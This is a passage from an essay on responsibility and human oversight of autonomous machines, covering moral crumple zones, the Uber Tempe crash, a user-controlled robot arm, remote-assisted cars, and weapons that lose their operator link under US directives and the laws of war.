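An overseer who can't prevent an accident may still take the blame for it. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. She argues that the human operator absorbs blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Her examples include the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them.

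A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits the pattern. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to intervene. The driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

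The safety driver deserved some of the blame, because their job was to watch the road and 5.6 seconds would have been enough time to brake. Elish's argument therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that operators are always scapegoats. But the driver's fault doesn't reduce Uber's, because the company had designed a system that depended on unbroken vigilance. The NTSB also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers.

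The tracing condition gives a way to divide responsibility. People should answer for what they could understand and change. A remote agent therefore answers for a careless reply, and the company answers for how it worded the question and what the car does with the reply. A stop button can confuse this division, because an investigator can ask why the user didn't press it in time even if the harm developed faster than anyone could react.

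### Directing one's own arm

The man in the wheelchair oversees the robot and is also the person most likely to get hurt. Catching errors is not his only reason to want control, because choosing when to drink, and from which cup, is part of living independently. Disability advocates speak of the *dignity of risk*, the idea that protecting people from every hazard also takes away choices that other adults make for themselves.

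Being able to choose, refuse and change his mind therefore matters most to him. He might reasonably accept an arm that spills one drink in 50 if the alternative is to wait for a carer, and a rule requiring a carer to stand by the stop button would leave him waiting anyway. Green's objection has less force here, because letting the man decide has value even when he decides badly.

The AI Act gives duties to the *deployer*, the organisation or person using the system, but its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. If the man uses his own robot arm at home, there may be no deployer with a duty to train him or arrange oversight, so the manufacturer has to build in whatever he needs. His right to take risks does not extend to endangering other people, so the arm should not need his permission to avoid a visitor's face.

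### Answering for a car among strangers

The people at risk never agreed to the arrangement, and the remote agent's independence is not at stake. The children boarding the bus in Austin couldn't choose the agent or stop the car. The agent's knowledge matters most here, followed by the agent's power to refuse. An agent who can't tell whether a bus's lights are flashing should be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should stay stopped until someone can tell.

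The agent also needs to know what an answer will do. If the wording of a question hides this, as it may have in Austin, whoever designed the question is at least as responsible for the result as the person who answered it. The power to redirect matters less for a car with its own safe fallback than for the wheelchair arm, because the car doesn't need a remote person to steer it out of trouble.

People who neither own nor operate a robot may still need some control over it, as firefighters did during the San Francisco blackout. Letting emergency crews directly make an autonomous car pull over would give control to people who understand the situation and need to act, but the company would have to prevent others from misusing it.

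### When a weapon loses its link

Suppose an operator marks a military vehicle as a target and the weapon loses its connection 60 seconds before impact. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 84 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 800. Civilians who were well clear when the operator chose the target may be beside it when the weapon arrives. They would be at risk even though the selection was correct and the weapon carried it out accurately, because nobody could cancel the strike.

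An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version dropped that rule. Its definitions still offer some protection, because a weapon intended to pick new targets would count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval. The old rule did not require a weapon to abandon a target that the operator had already marked.

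As a more general safeguard, the 2023 directive requires a weapon to end an attack or get further input from its operator if it can't complete the attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. Without a link to the operator, it has to end the attack. This works only if someone set suitable limits and the weapon can detect that it has reached them. A weapon can easily check a time limit, but telling whether the people near the vehicle are civilians is much harder.

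The law of war raises the same difficulty. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that harm to civilians would be excessive. An operator who has lost the link to the robot can no longer receive new information that would show either of these things.

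Ending every attack when the link fails would be the cautious default, but an enemy could then defeat the weapon by jamming its radio. Some military writers therefore place human judgement earlier. War on the Rocks, discussing possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, emphasises the human role in authorising force before deployment. This realistically describes the control that remains after a link fails, but the operator has the difficult task of foreseeing, before launch, what might change around the target and deciding how long the selection stays valid.
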